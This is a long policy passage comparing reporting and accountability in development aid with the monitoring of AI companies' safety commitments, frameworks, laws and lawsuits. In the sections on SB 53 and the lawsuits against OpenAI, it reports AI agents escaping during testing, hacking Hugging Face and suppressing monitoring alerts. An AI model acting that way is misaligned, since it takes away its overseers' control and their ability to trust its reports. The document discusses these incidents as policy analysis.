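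The charity adapts by hiring people who write good reports. Its managers learn that donors notice a late report sooner than a bad clinic, and they start to prefer work that fits the reporting form. Health talks, for example, are easy to count. Persuading the district to pay its nurses on time might do more good, but it could take two years and would give them no number to report until it succeeded, so they drop it.

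### The Grand Bargain's 51 commitments

In May 2016, 18 donor countries and 16 aid organisations agreed the Grand Bargain, a set of 51 voluntary commitments to make humanitarian aid more efficient. Donors would give more flexible funding over longer periods, and agencies would be more open about how they spent it. Donors also promised to simplify the reports they required. Each signatory would report on its own progress every year, and independent researchers would review the results.

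The Grand Bargain was partly meant to reduce paperwork, but it initially added some. *Grand Bargain annual independent report 2019* (Metcalfe-Hough, Fenton and Poole, 2019) found that signatories were complaining about a heavy bureaucratic burden. Many commitments were vague, and few had targets or deadlines. The signatories had picked out 11 "core commitments" in 2018, but the other 40 remained in place.

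The five-year review drew on self-reports from 61 of the 63 signatories. In it, Metcalfe-Hough, Fenton and colleagues (2021), in *The Grand Bargain at five years*, called the process "complex and burdensome" and thought it "frankly remarkable" that signatories still took part. They also concluded that self-reports followed by a public review had been effective in holding signatories to account. Progress varied a lot by subject:

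| Subject | Position by the end of 2020 | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Aid given as cash | Every agency running aid operations used it in some form | Steady leadership from Britain and the World Food Programme |
| Support for local organisations | 13 signatories passed at least 25% of their humanitarian money to local partners | Detailed guidance and sustained attention |
| Joint analysis of needs | Agencies had agreed a shared method | Cooperation, after a difficult start |
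| Simpler reporting | 28 funders used a common template | A technical problem that experts could solve |
| Flexible funding | 17 of 25 donors met a 30% target, but the wider system had not changed | Political resistance and an unrealistic timetable |
| Openness about spending | Signatories concentrated on publishing to one data standard | Some lacked the skills or money to use it |
| Lower management costs | Some joint purchasing and a shared UN portal for partners | A "shopping list" of promises, with no agreement on what savings to expect |
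| A say for people receiving aid | Agencies collected more feedback but still mostly gave what they and donors wanted to give | No real incentive to change |

The reviewers thought signatories had spent too much effort on technical work when the main obstacles were political. Specialists can design a form, but they need a minister to agree to give up control over how an agency spends the money.

### What happened to the common template

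The template is called "8+3" because it has eight core questions for everyone and up to three more that each funder can choose. In the clinic example, if all eight donors adopted it, the charity would answer the eight core questions once and at most 24 others, or 32 instead of 200. If only two donors adopted it, the charity would still have 150 questions from the other six, plus up to 14 from the template. The total could then be 164, a reduction of less than a fifth even though a quarter of the donors had switched.

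Of the 28 funders using the template by the end of 2020, only nine had made it the standard for their civil society partners. Two years later, over half of the signatories that give grants were using it, according to *The Grand Bargain in 2022* (Metcalfe-Hough, Fenton and Manji, 2023). But many used it for only a few partners or countries, or made it optional.

By then the signatories had narrowed their joint work to two priorities: better funding, and more support for local organisations and for participation by the people receiving aid. Most of them thought this had worked, and progress continued on several subjects that were no longer priorities, which is encouraging for anyone afraid to drop an indicator. But signatories of every kind still doubted that the benefits of taking part justified the burden, and Metcalfe-Hough and colleagues advised them to reduce the self-reporting.

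The research organisation Development Initiatives redesigned the reports. Its *Final proposal for revised Grand Bargain 3.0 self-reporting* (2024) also describes the old process as "overly burdensome" and its data as often poor. The new version removed repeated questions and several indicators, including the share of funders using the 8+3 template. This shortened the signatories' own reports, but they no longer report each year on whether they have reduced reporting for others. An independent report planned for 2026 was supposed to return to the subject.

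Signatories still had trouble answering the questions that remained after the reporting form was shortened. In the first round with fewer questions, 57 signatories reported by mid-September 2024. The Grand Bargain Secretariat's *Highlights of the 2024 Grand Bargain Self-Reporting Cycle* (2024) notes that 26 of 51 had trouble tracking money to local organisations, and that the secretariat had limited means of verifying the figures. Even the best-known target, for 25% of humanitarian money to reach local organisations as directly as possible, has been hard to measure. Devex's *Why the Grand Bargain failed to deliver its promise of local funding* reports that two groups of researchers put the share that went directly to local organisations in 2022 at 1.8% and 1.2%.

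Meanwhile, donors were asking for more detailed reports. At a meeting in June 2024, some signatories listed this among the trends that went against their commitments, according to a note from the IASC (2024), the forum where the main humanitarian agencies coordinate. A year later, after severe funding cuts, signatories promised again to use the template and to share their audits of partners. ICVA's *Joint Statement on efficiency measures in response to the humanitarian funding crisis* (2025) lists twenty endorsers as of 22 July, but not the United States or the European Commission, two of the largest donors.

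The current phase of the Grand Bargain runs until 2026, when the signatories were due to decide whether to continue. Guidorzi, in *The Grand Bargain Annual Meeting*, reports that at their October 2025 meeting a large majority wanted to keep it but change it significantly, perhaps including its name. But NEAR, a network of local organisations, calls the model of a bargain steered mainly by international organisations "not only ineffective but … no longer legitimate" in *Under pressure* (2025). Oxfam (2026) reports that the steering group was consulting signatories in 2026 on what should come next.

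### When control from headquarters does harm

Andrew Natsios, who ran USAID from 2001 to 2006, thinks excessive measurement changes which programmes exist. His 2010 essay, *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development*, argues that the more transformational a programme is, the harder it is to measure. Handing out medicines produces a monthly count, while building a health ministry that can buy and distribute its own takes many years and may fail. "Counter-bureaucracy" is his term for the auditors, budget officials and congressional staff who oversee USAID. Natsios says they suffer from "obsessive measurement disorder" and push the agency towards programmes that are easy to measure, such as handing out medicines.

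This is plausible as a description of incentives but hard to test as a general law. If nobody can measure what a programme achieves, it is hard to know whether the programme was transformational. Vaccination is easy to measure, yet it has saved many lives.

The political scientist Dan Honig tested a narrower claim in *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), using ratings of more than 14,000 projects from nine aid agencies. Some agencies let field staff make most decisions, while others controlled them from headquarters through targets and reports. Projects generally did worse in unstable countries, but the decline was steeper for agencies with tight headquarters control. Field staff at those agencies could see when a plan had stopped making sense but were not free to change it. Honig also compared American and British projects in Liberia and South Africa in detail.

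Tight control did little harm, and sometimes helped, where headquarters could easily verify the work. An official in Washington can tell from a few measurements whether a contractor has built a road, but cannot tell whether an adviser has improved a ministry. An adviser given a target such as "number of civil servants trained" may run courses nobody needs.

Honig's evidence is limited because agencies mostly rated their own projects, and the nine agencies differ in many ways besides how much freedom they give staff. Comparing each agency's projects with its own projects elsewhere removes the effect of some of these differences, such as a habit of generous rating, but not all of them.

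For AI companies, the finding is another reason to reserve firm targets for things that are easy to check, such as reporting an incident on time, and to leave researchers more freedom in how they look for new risks. The companies still need monitoring because, unlike Honig's field staff, they may lose money by doing what the public wants.

From 2010 Britain's aid ministry, DFID, organised much of its work around headline results, such as the number of children it supported in school, a count that includes children who attend but learn nothing. The Independent Commission for Aid Impact, the country's aid watchdog, reviewed this "results agenda" in *DFID's Approach to Delivering Impact* (2015). It credited the agenda with more disciplined measurement and better accountability, but found that some of DFID's tools drew attention to the quantity of results over their quality, and to short-term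 results over lasting change.

### What would be lost without the figures

The watchdog did not recommend giving up measurement, and the Grand Bargain shows why that would be a mistake. Signatories had reported so little usable data that its supporters struggled to rebut the claim that it had achieved nothing, which the 2023 reviewers also thought was wrong. Organisations that complain about reporting may therefore later be unable to defend their own work.

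Asking a question can also draw attention to a neglected subject. The original commitments did not mention gender equality, so a small group of signatories got a question about it added to the self-reports. By the 2020 round, every signatory that reported had described its efforts. The answers were only descriptions, and some of the work would have happened anyway, but Metcalfe-Hough and colleagues thought the question had made signatories more accountable to each other.

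Measurement also protects people who have little influence. Without figures on local funding, donors could go on praising local leadership without anyone being able to show how little money reaches local organisations directly. In *Protecting Progress on Localization*, a post on Oxfam America's blog, lorev puts the share at less than 4% of humanitarian money.

### What AI companies report in late 2026

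Large AI companies now have several official bodies to report to. The EU's code asks companies with the most capable models for detailed safety reports, and California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, was amended to follow California's more closely and takes effect in January 2027, so companies are preparing for it now. Under the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began in 2023, companies can also answer a questionnaire that the OECD publishes.

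| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | G7 Hiroshima Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, but supports legal duties | Mandatory | Mandatory from January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Safety framework | Goes to the EU's AI Office | Company publishes it and reviews it yearly | Much as in California | Company describes how it manages risk |
| New model | Detailed report to the AI Office; documentation for business customers | Public report by the day of release | Much as in California | No separate report for each model |
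| Serious incident | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Company describes how it handles incidents |
| Main reader | EU officials | The public and state emergency officials | The public and a new state office | The public |

The overlap is largest for safety frameworks. A company has to explain what risks it looks for, how it tests for them and who decides on a release, and the truthful answers are the same under EU and California law. Even so, companies have reasons to write separate documents. One is the threat of penalties, which gives them reason to keep the legal version narrow. In December 2025, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for California's law in addition to its existing voluntary framework.

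Incident reports look similar but are harder to combine. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt. Under the EU code, the company should report a serious security breach like this within five days. California's law covers stolen weights only if the theft causes death or injury, so the company may not have to report it to the state.

One report could still serve most of these readers. A public core would cover the framework, the tests on each new model, the outsiders who took part and the remaining risks. Confidential annexes would hold details that only regulators should see. A company could report incidents on one form, using the widest applicable definition and the shortest applicable deadline. It would then report some events that a particular regulator had not asked about, but that seems better than running several procedures during an emergency. The company could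 answer much of the Hiroshima questionnaire with links to the public core.

The 8+3 template shows how this could fail. If regulators accepted the common report but kept their own forms, they would only add another report. They would have to agree to drop the old forms, which is a political decision. SB 53 has a useful provision that lets California designate a federal incident-reporting rule that companies may follow instead of the state's own.

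A single report has disadvantages too. Companies would lobby hard over its contents, and if it omitted a question, they would not have to answer it for any regulator. Separate reports let regulators compare a company's accounts and notice contradictions, but only if they see each other's files.

### Which decision would the number change?

A simple test can keep the common report short. For each indicator, the monitor names a decision that its value could change, who would make that decision, and roughly what value would change it. If the monitor cannot name one, the indicator goes. For the invented company with the Seoul pledge, the results might be:

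| Indicator | Decision it could change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours outside experts need to get past the safeguards | Executives delay the next release if the figure is below 50 | Keep |
| Share of threshold comparisons signed on time | The auditor inspects more records if any are late | Keep |
| Days taken to respond to an outside tester's warning | A regulator asks for the safety case after 30 days | Keep |
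| Number of employees who took a safety course | None | Drop |
| Number of safety papers published | None | Drop |

Passing the test is not quite enough, because an indicator can be useful and still cost too much. It is worth collecting if:

chance that it changes a decision × benefit of the better decision > cost of collecting it

Suppose outside testing costs $200,000 and has a 5% chance of leading the company to fix a flaw that would have caused $20 million of damage. The expected benefit is $1 million, so the testing is worth it. Counting how many employees took a course might cost only $2,000, but that money is wasted if nobody would act on the answer. Nobody will know the real numbers precisely, but a rough guess is often enough to tell such cases apart.

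The company should not apply the test alone, since it could easily say that no embarrassing figure would change its decisions. The test should also count decisions made by customers, employees and legislators. The share of funders using the 8+3 template would then have passed, because charities could have used it to decide which donors to press. Dropping that figure from the yearly reports was probably a mistake.

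Some information matters only after something has gone wrong. An investigator may need a test log from two years earlier that nobody had reason to read at the time. Keeping such records is much less work than summarising them in quarterly reports, so the company should have to keep them but not summarise them.

The monitor should also ask whether an indicator *could* change a decision, not only whether it has. A count of attempts to steal model weights might stay at zero for five years and change no decisions, but a regulator would act on the first attempt.

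## Attaching consequences and controlling revisions

A finding that a company broke its promise changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. In development aid, the donor often does, but AI companies have no donor, and this weakened the White House pledges.

A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* examined one of the pledges, to reward outsiders who find flaws. OpenAI's reward scheme excluded flaws in its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought such schemes arguably still complied because the pledge was so vague. No binding rules required the companies to do better. Chris Painter of METR said that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

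### Who could take the donor's place

Several groups have some power over AI companies, but each has a reason not to use it or trouble using it well:

| Who | What they could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Fine a company or order it to change | They need a law that covers the promise |
| Courts | Order changes, or take profits made by deception | Someone has to sue, and cases can take years |
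| Government buyers | Write safety conditions into contracts | They want the best model, and few companies make one |
| Insurers | Charge careless companies more, or refuse cover | They have few past losses on which to base a price |
| Investors | Replace executives or withhold money | Safety work may delay the revenue they are waiting for |
| The public | Switch to a competitor, or press politicians to act | Most people cannot judge the evidence |

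Governments can also get results just by asking. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. So a company will hold back a valuable product if the government wants it to. But the officials were worried about what the models could do, and did not consider whether the companies had kept their promises.

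### Paying for results

A donor's most direct lever is to pay only for results. Whether this works is hard to test, because a clinic that joins such a scheme usually gets more money, more freedom to spend it and more inspections, as well as a reward for each patient. A fair test therefore needs a second group of clinics that get the same money without conditions.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of mothers give birth in a clinic in areas where clinics get no new money, 60% where they get an unconditional grant, and 62% where they get the same amount as payment for results. The money alone accounts for 10 of the 12 points between the first and last groups, so comparing only those two would overstate the effect of tying payment to results.

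Researchers ran a trial like this in 30 districts of Zambia. *Cost–effectiveness of results-based financing, Zambia* reports that they matched the districts in threes and randomly gave one of each three payment for results, one unconditional funding and one nothing extra. Each group had about 175 clinics. The two funded groups were supposed to get roughly equal amounts, but clinics paid for results could spend up to 60% of the money on staff bonuses, leaving as little as $4,000 of every $10,000 for running costs such as medicines and repairs. Clinics with unconditional funding had to spend all of it on running costs. Even this trial could not completely separate the effect of the reward from the effect of how clinics spent the money.

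The best summary of the evidence is probably the World Bank's *Improving Effective Coverage in Health*, which draws on many rigorous studies. It found that payment for results could produce substantial gains in poor countries with centralised health systems, compared with leaving things as they were, but that its advantage over giving clinics an operating budget directly was "less clear". The Bank's announcement of the findings, *Focus on Quality Key to Effective Healthcare Reform in Developing Nations* (2022), said that these schemes increased the number of patients but often failed to improve the quality of their care. The Bank, which itself ties lending to results, suggested that reformers may need to move away from performance pay while keeping the direct funding, the autonomy and the openness.

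Some evidence favours rewarding results. *Effect of performance-based financing on health service delivery* (Sato and Belel, 2020) compared the two approaches in the Nigerian state of Adamawa and found that most services, including antenatal visits and births with a skilled attendant, increased more at clinics paid for results. However, the data came from the clinics' own monthly reports, and Gavi's experience suggests caution about any figure that earns money for whoever reports it. *Impacts of performance-based financing on health system performance* (Shapira, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues, 2023), a study of a very large scheme in the Democratic Republic of Congo, describes the evidence on such programmes as "fragmented and inconclusive".

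These findings only partly apply to AI companies. A clinic without medicines can do a lot with a grant, even one without conditions, but OpenAI already has the money to test its models. If a government paid an AI company for safety results, almost all of any improvement would have to come from the incentive, and the evidence from clinics is weakest on the effect of incentives. The bodies that check AI companies are much more like the clinics. Qualified auditors are scarce, so giving testing organisations a steady budget may do more good than paying them for each flaw they find.

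### Publicity and the right to appeal

Donors also rely on publicity. Many have access-to-information policies, which let anyone ask for documents about a project. Some policies also let people appeal a refusal to a body independent of the donor's staff. In *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?*, Honig, Lall and Parks tested whether these policies made projects better, using the fact that donors adopted them at different times. They had ratings for 20,686 projects, financed by 12 donors in 183 countries, on a scale from 1 (highly unsatisfactory) to 6 (highly satisfactory).

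An access policy, with or without appeals, raised the average project rating by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. A policy with independent appeals raised it by 0.29, enough to move a project from the middle of the ranking to almost the 60th percentile. In the analysis that separated the two effects, projects under a policy without appeals did slightly worse than projects under no policy, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

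They think this is because officials can refuse embarrassing requests on technical grounds and outsiders seldom know enough to object. Appeals make a refusal riskier. In 2011 an activist from the Turkish city of Bartın asked the World Bank about a disaster recovery project, was refused, and lost two appeals because the records did not exist. But Bank staff had spent a lot of time on the case and paid closer attention to the rules afterwards. One remembered that they "were all frightened".

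Most of the benefit seems to come from this kind of anticipation. The World Bank decided only 71 appeals between 2010 and mid-2019, only ten of them before the project had ended. Appeals also helped more in countries with a free press and active citizens, where people were more likely to use them.

The effect is useful but modest, about a quarter of the usual spread in ratings. Donors may have introduced appeals alongside other reforms, so appeals may not account for all of it. Because donor staff produced some of the ratings, part of the improvement might also have been more generous marking by staff who expected scrutiny.

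AI companies' redactions are not subject to independent appeal. METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted something from a review, but nobody can overrule the redaction. A small panel with security clearance could read disputed passages and decide whether the public should see them. It would need to hear few cases, because one ruling can settle many similar ones. In 2008 Britain's information commissioner made DFID publish the winning bid for a consultancy contract, and DFID then began accepting similar requests automatically. A ruling on whether a company may hide how much computing power it gave its safety tests could have the same effect.

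### California's law and its first dispute

SB 53 is the most direct attempt so far to attach a consequence to AI companies' own promises, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The title of a Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the approach. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to check what they say. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

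The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for hacking risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company's framework required for models with that rating.

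OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It read the wording as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high hacking risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but said it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

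The dispute would have been very unlikely if the framework had included a table listing the safeguard for each rating. But it also depended on a fact that nobody could measure, so even a clear rule might have left room for argument.

SB 53 did not cover the biggest AI safety incident of the year, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

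### The lawsuits against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November 2026, using older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure conditions under constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies and missing signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of withholding details from investigators.

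The penalty for each violation is small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, and that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If a court counted 80 violations, one per incident, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted every misleading statement or every person who read one. The court orders the state is seeking probably matter more to OpenAI, since they would force it to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

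OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is less than three weeks old, and the lawsuit's claims are still allegations.

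If Bonta wins, voluntary promises will be much easier to enforce. Under a law against deception, the state can argue that customers reasonably understood "secure" to mean something the company knew was untrue. It does not have to show that the company broke a precise rule in its framework, so vague wording protects a company less than it did in the Codex dispute.

Other states have sued over different kinds of safety claim. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging fraudulent misrepresentation among ten counts and seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In October, eight more attorneys general sued over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. They used a consumer-protection template from a case against Meta, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).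 After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The EU can impose the largest fines but has the shortest enforcement record. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission does not seem to have imposed any such fines yet, which is unsurprising after four months.

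### How penalties can backfire

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". Like a demand for precise wording, such a law may lead companies to promise less. A legal minimum would limit this, because a company could not lower it by editing its own plan. Regulators could also reserve the largest fines for breaches of the minimum and be more lenient about failures to meet more ambitious commitments.

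Penalties can also discourage honesty. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A company that had never looked for this problem would have given Bonta less evidence to cite. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The equivalent for AI companies would be little or no penalty for incidents they report on time and a heavy penalty for incidents they hide. Under that rule, OpenAI would have much less to fear from the 27 incidents it disclosed than from the other 53 or more.

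### Whether rankings change anything

A public ranking needs no legal power. The best known is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose July edition graded nine companies from A to F. The top three scores have barely moved since the summer before:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.01 (C) |

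eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the part of the index on existential safety, which covers preparation for catastrophic failures, no company did better than D+ and six got an F. The index now uses 37 indicators and has changed some of them since 2025, so gains of a tenth or two may mean nothing.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports some movement lower in the ranking, with Meta rising from sixth to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh. Meta may have been responding to its earlier grade, but California's law also took effect between the two rankings. The same reviewers found that all of the top four had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at dangerous thresholds. A company can therefore lead the ranking in the year it weakens or drops its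 most important promise, because the ranking compares companies on dozens of measures.

The index might have more effect if a decision depended on it. According to eWeek, it is more useful for comparing suppliers' governance than for choosing a product. A government buyer could, for example, require a minimum grade for safety frameworks and drop suppliers that fell below it. Companies would then start to game the grade, so the buyer would need the same safeguards as for any other indicator.

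### When a changed promise is a sign of learning

The index's reviewers described the weaker pause commitments as "moving the goalposts". Many aid workers would be slower to condemn a change of plan, because they have seen the damage done by rigid plans. Their alternative is adaptive management, in which staff try something on a small scale, quickly check whether it is working, and revise the plan.

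The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock have argued influentially for working this way on problems nobody yet knows how to solve. They warn that governments under pressure to reform often copy the appearance of a good institution without its ability to function, for example by creating an anti-corruption agency that has a law and a logo but can't do anything. An AI company could do the same by publishing a polished framework to satisfy a law, and strictly enforcing the text would not help much.

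Changes low in the results chain are generally easier to defend than changes near the top. Suppose nurses in the measles programme find that herding families never visit the clinics, so they start vaccinating at livestock markets. They have changed an activity but kept the 90% target. If the ministry instead lowers the target to 60% because 90% is proving difficult, that is a retreat, however sensible the reasons, because the children who miss out can still catch measles.

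Sometimes the top-level target should change too. If doctors discovered that malaria was causing most child deaths, it would be foolish to keep spending the whole budget on measles. They could show people the evidence and replace the old target with another one for saving children.

### Two safety frameworks rewritten

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and Anthropic revised its own in February 2026. Both were responding to the possibility that a company's caution achieves little if its competitors are careless.

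| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What became weaker | It may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | It no longer commits to pausing if the required safeguards are not ready |
| Reason given | A competitor's release could change the overall level of risk | Some promises make sense only if competitors match them |
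| What it offered in return | To announce any such change, and to stay more protective than the competitor | To publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models |

OpenAI's version has a clear advantage because the original promise stands until a particular event happens, and the company must say publicly when it thinks the event has happened. Anthropic removed its promise before any such event, so outsiders can no longer hold the company to it. But Anthropic gave them more information in exchange, and METR's criticisms of its monitoring came from reading one of the new risk reports. Anthropic also delayed a training run in November 2026, when its framework no longer committed it to pause, so the weaker wording has not always made the company less cautious.

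OpenAI also stopped treating mass persuasion as one of the risks its framework tracks, and said it would address it through its usage rules instead. This may be reasonable, but a monitor who read only the framework would no longer see how OpenAI handles that risk. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the company had also narrowed its commitment to test fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this out of its list of changes.

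Both companies at least announced that they were making revisions. Stelling and colleagues found that two other companies had weakened their wording without a clear explanation.

### Rules for revising a commitment

Four rules would make it much easier to tell learning from weakening.

The first is a dated log of every change, with the old and new wording side by side. A company's own summary is not enough, as Adler's discovery shows. Anyone with both versions can produce a full comparison in seconds, so the company should keep every old version on its website.

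The company should also give a checkable reason for each change. "We simplified the text" doesn't explain why the change was needed, whereas readers can use the scores to confirm a reason like "This test no longer distinguishes between our models, because the last three all scored above 95%." If the reason is that competitors are careless, the company should name the promise it would restore if they became more careful.

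A company should give notice before it changes its safety framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days after the change. By then, it may have already released the model that gave it a reason to make the change. Advance notice of, say, 60 days would give critics time to object. A company should be free to tighten its safeguards immediately, since waiting would prolong the danger. If it has to loosen one in an emergency, the exception should expire after a month unless an outside reviewer agrees to it.

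OpenAI's account of its "ambiguous" wording shows why advance notice matters. OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. A useful test of a revision is whether it would change any decision. Under the Midas Project's reading, the model needed extra safeguards, and under OpenAI's it did not. The change, or at least the clarification, therefore mattered, and users should have heard about it before the release.

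The last rule is to score the company against the old text as well as the new one. The invented company with the Seoul pledge promised that its safeguards, which held for 10 hours at baseline, would hold for 100 hours by December 2027. Suppose it cuts the target to 50 hours in mid-2027, and testers then need 60 hours to break the safeguards.

| Text | Target | Result | Share of distance covered |
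|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 hours | 60 hours: missed | 56% |
| Revised | 50 hours | 60 hours: met | 125% |

A monitor who published only the second row would report a success. With both rows, readers can see that the safeguards improved a good deal but the company still fell well short of its original promise. The monitor should keep publishing both until the original deadline passes, or for a couple of years if the promise had no deadline.

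Double scoring can be unfair to a company that had a good reason to revise its commitment. If the old text required a test that every model now passes, nobody gains from running it for another two years. An outside reviewer could confirm that the replacement is at least as demanding, perhaps by running both tests on an older model known to be dangerous. The monitor could then retire the old row and note the date and reason.

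## Five real commitments put through the whole procedure

The steps from wording to consequences come down to seven questions that a monitor can ask about any commitment:

1. Could someone check the wording?
2. Is there a credible link to lower risk?
3. Is there an indicator with a baseline?
4. Can an outsider get the evidence?
5. How could the party that made the promise game it?
6. Could anyone show an effect?
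7. What follows a breach?

Three promises by companies and two by governments get very different answers.

### The Seoul deadline for safety frameworks

At Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to stop any model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold, which is very hard to verify. In the text published by the UK Government, they also made the much simpler promise that each would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

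This wording has an actor, an output and a date, so most of it is easy to check. The loose part is what counts as a framework. METR's count of twelve published frameworks includes a draft from xAI and leaves out the borderline documents from IBM and Samsung, so the score depends on how strict the monitor is. It also depends on whether the monitor counts all twenty signatories or only the original sixteen, whom Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* names:

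| What counts as a framework | All 20 signatories | Original 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A document on severe risks that is not a draft | 11 (55%) | 9 (56%) |
| The same, plus xAI's draft | 12 (60%) | 10 (63%) |
| The same, plus IBM's and Samsung's documents | 14 (70%) | 12 (75%) |

The middle row seems fairest. xAI's draft did address severe risks, while Samsung's and IBM's documents did not meet that part of the promise.

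Five companies published well before the deadline. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments were released. Naver and Magic published later in 2024. The other seven (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI) published around the time of the summit, so any that were late missed the deadline by a few weeks at most. xAI did not replace its draft with a final version until August 2025, so on the strictest reading it was six months late. METR still counted only twelve frameworks in December 2025, so companies that missed the deadline by more than a few weeks mostly did not publish at all.

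These dates also help with attribution. The pledge cannot have caused the three frameworks that already existed. It may well have influenced the seven that appeared around the deadline, because companies working independently would be unlikely to finish at the same time. But the summit was a good occasion for publicity, so some companies might have published for it even without the pledge.

Publishing a framework can reduce risk only indirectly. It lets employees, regulators and journalists compare a company's conduct with its own rules, but this helps only if the rules are demanding and someone acts on a breach. Stelling and colleagues' median score of 18% suggests that many of the rules are not very demanding. A company could also game the deadline by retitling an old policy.

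Missing the deadline brought bad publicity but no formal penalty. ITU mentions a civil-society "Seoul Commitment Tracker" that came out after the deadline, which shows how easily outsiders could check this promise.

In another, less discussed promise in the same text, the companies said they could change their approach as the science developed but would publicly explain the changes and their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for some of the changes that weakened xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Both companies may therefore have met the deadline and later broken this promise.

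Twelve companies kept the promise to publish a framework and six broke it. IBM and Samsung probably fell short, though their cases are arguable. There is much less evidence that the twelve frameworks reduced risk.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", as Fortune (2024) quotes the announcement. (Compute is computing power.)

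Journalists read this commitment in different ways, even though it gives a percentage. The Decoder took it to mean 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include everything it would buy in that time. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and would have 2,000 by July 2027. It would owe the project 20 units on the first reading and 400 on the second. The words "to date" favour the first reading, but a reader who remembered only "20% of OpenAI's compute" would expect 400 units.

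In May 2024, about six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had never given it the promised computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that same month. Several people in a position to know gave the same account, which is fairly strong evidence that the company was not keeping its promise. But they were anonymous, and Wang and colleagues, for example, would not have used their evidence when scoring the White House pledges.

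A monitor who wanted to confirm the leak would need to calculate:

share = computing power used for alignment research ÷ computing power secured by July 2023

OpenAI has not published either number. Even if someone leaked how much the team had used, it would mean little without the total OpenAI had secured by July 2023. A team that had used 3 units would have received its full 20% if the total was 15 units, but only 3% if it was 100.

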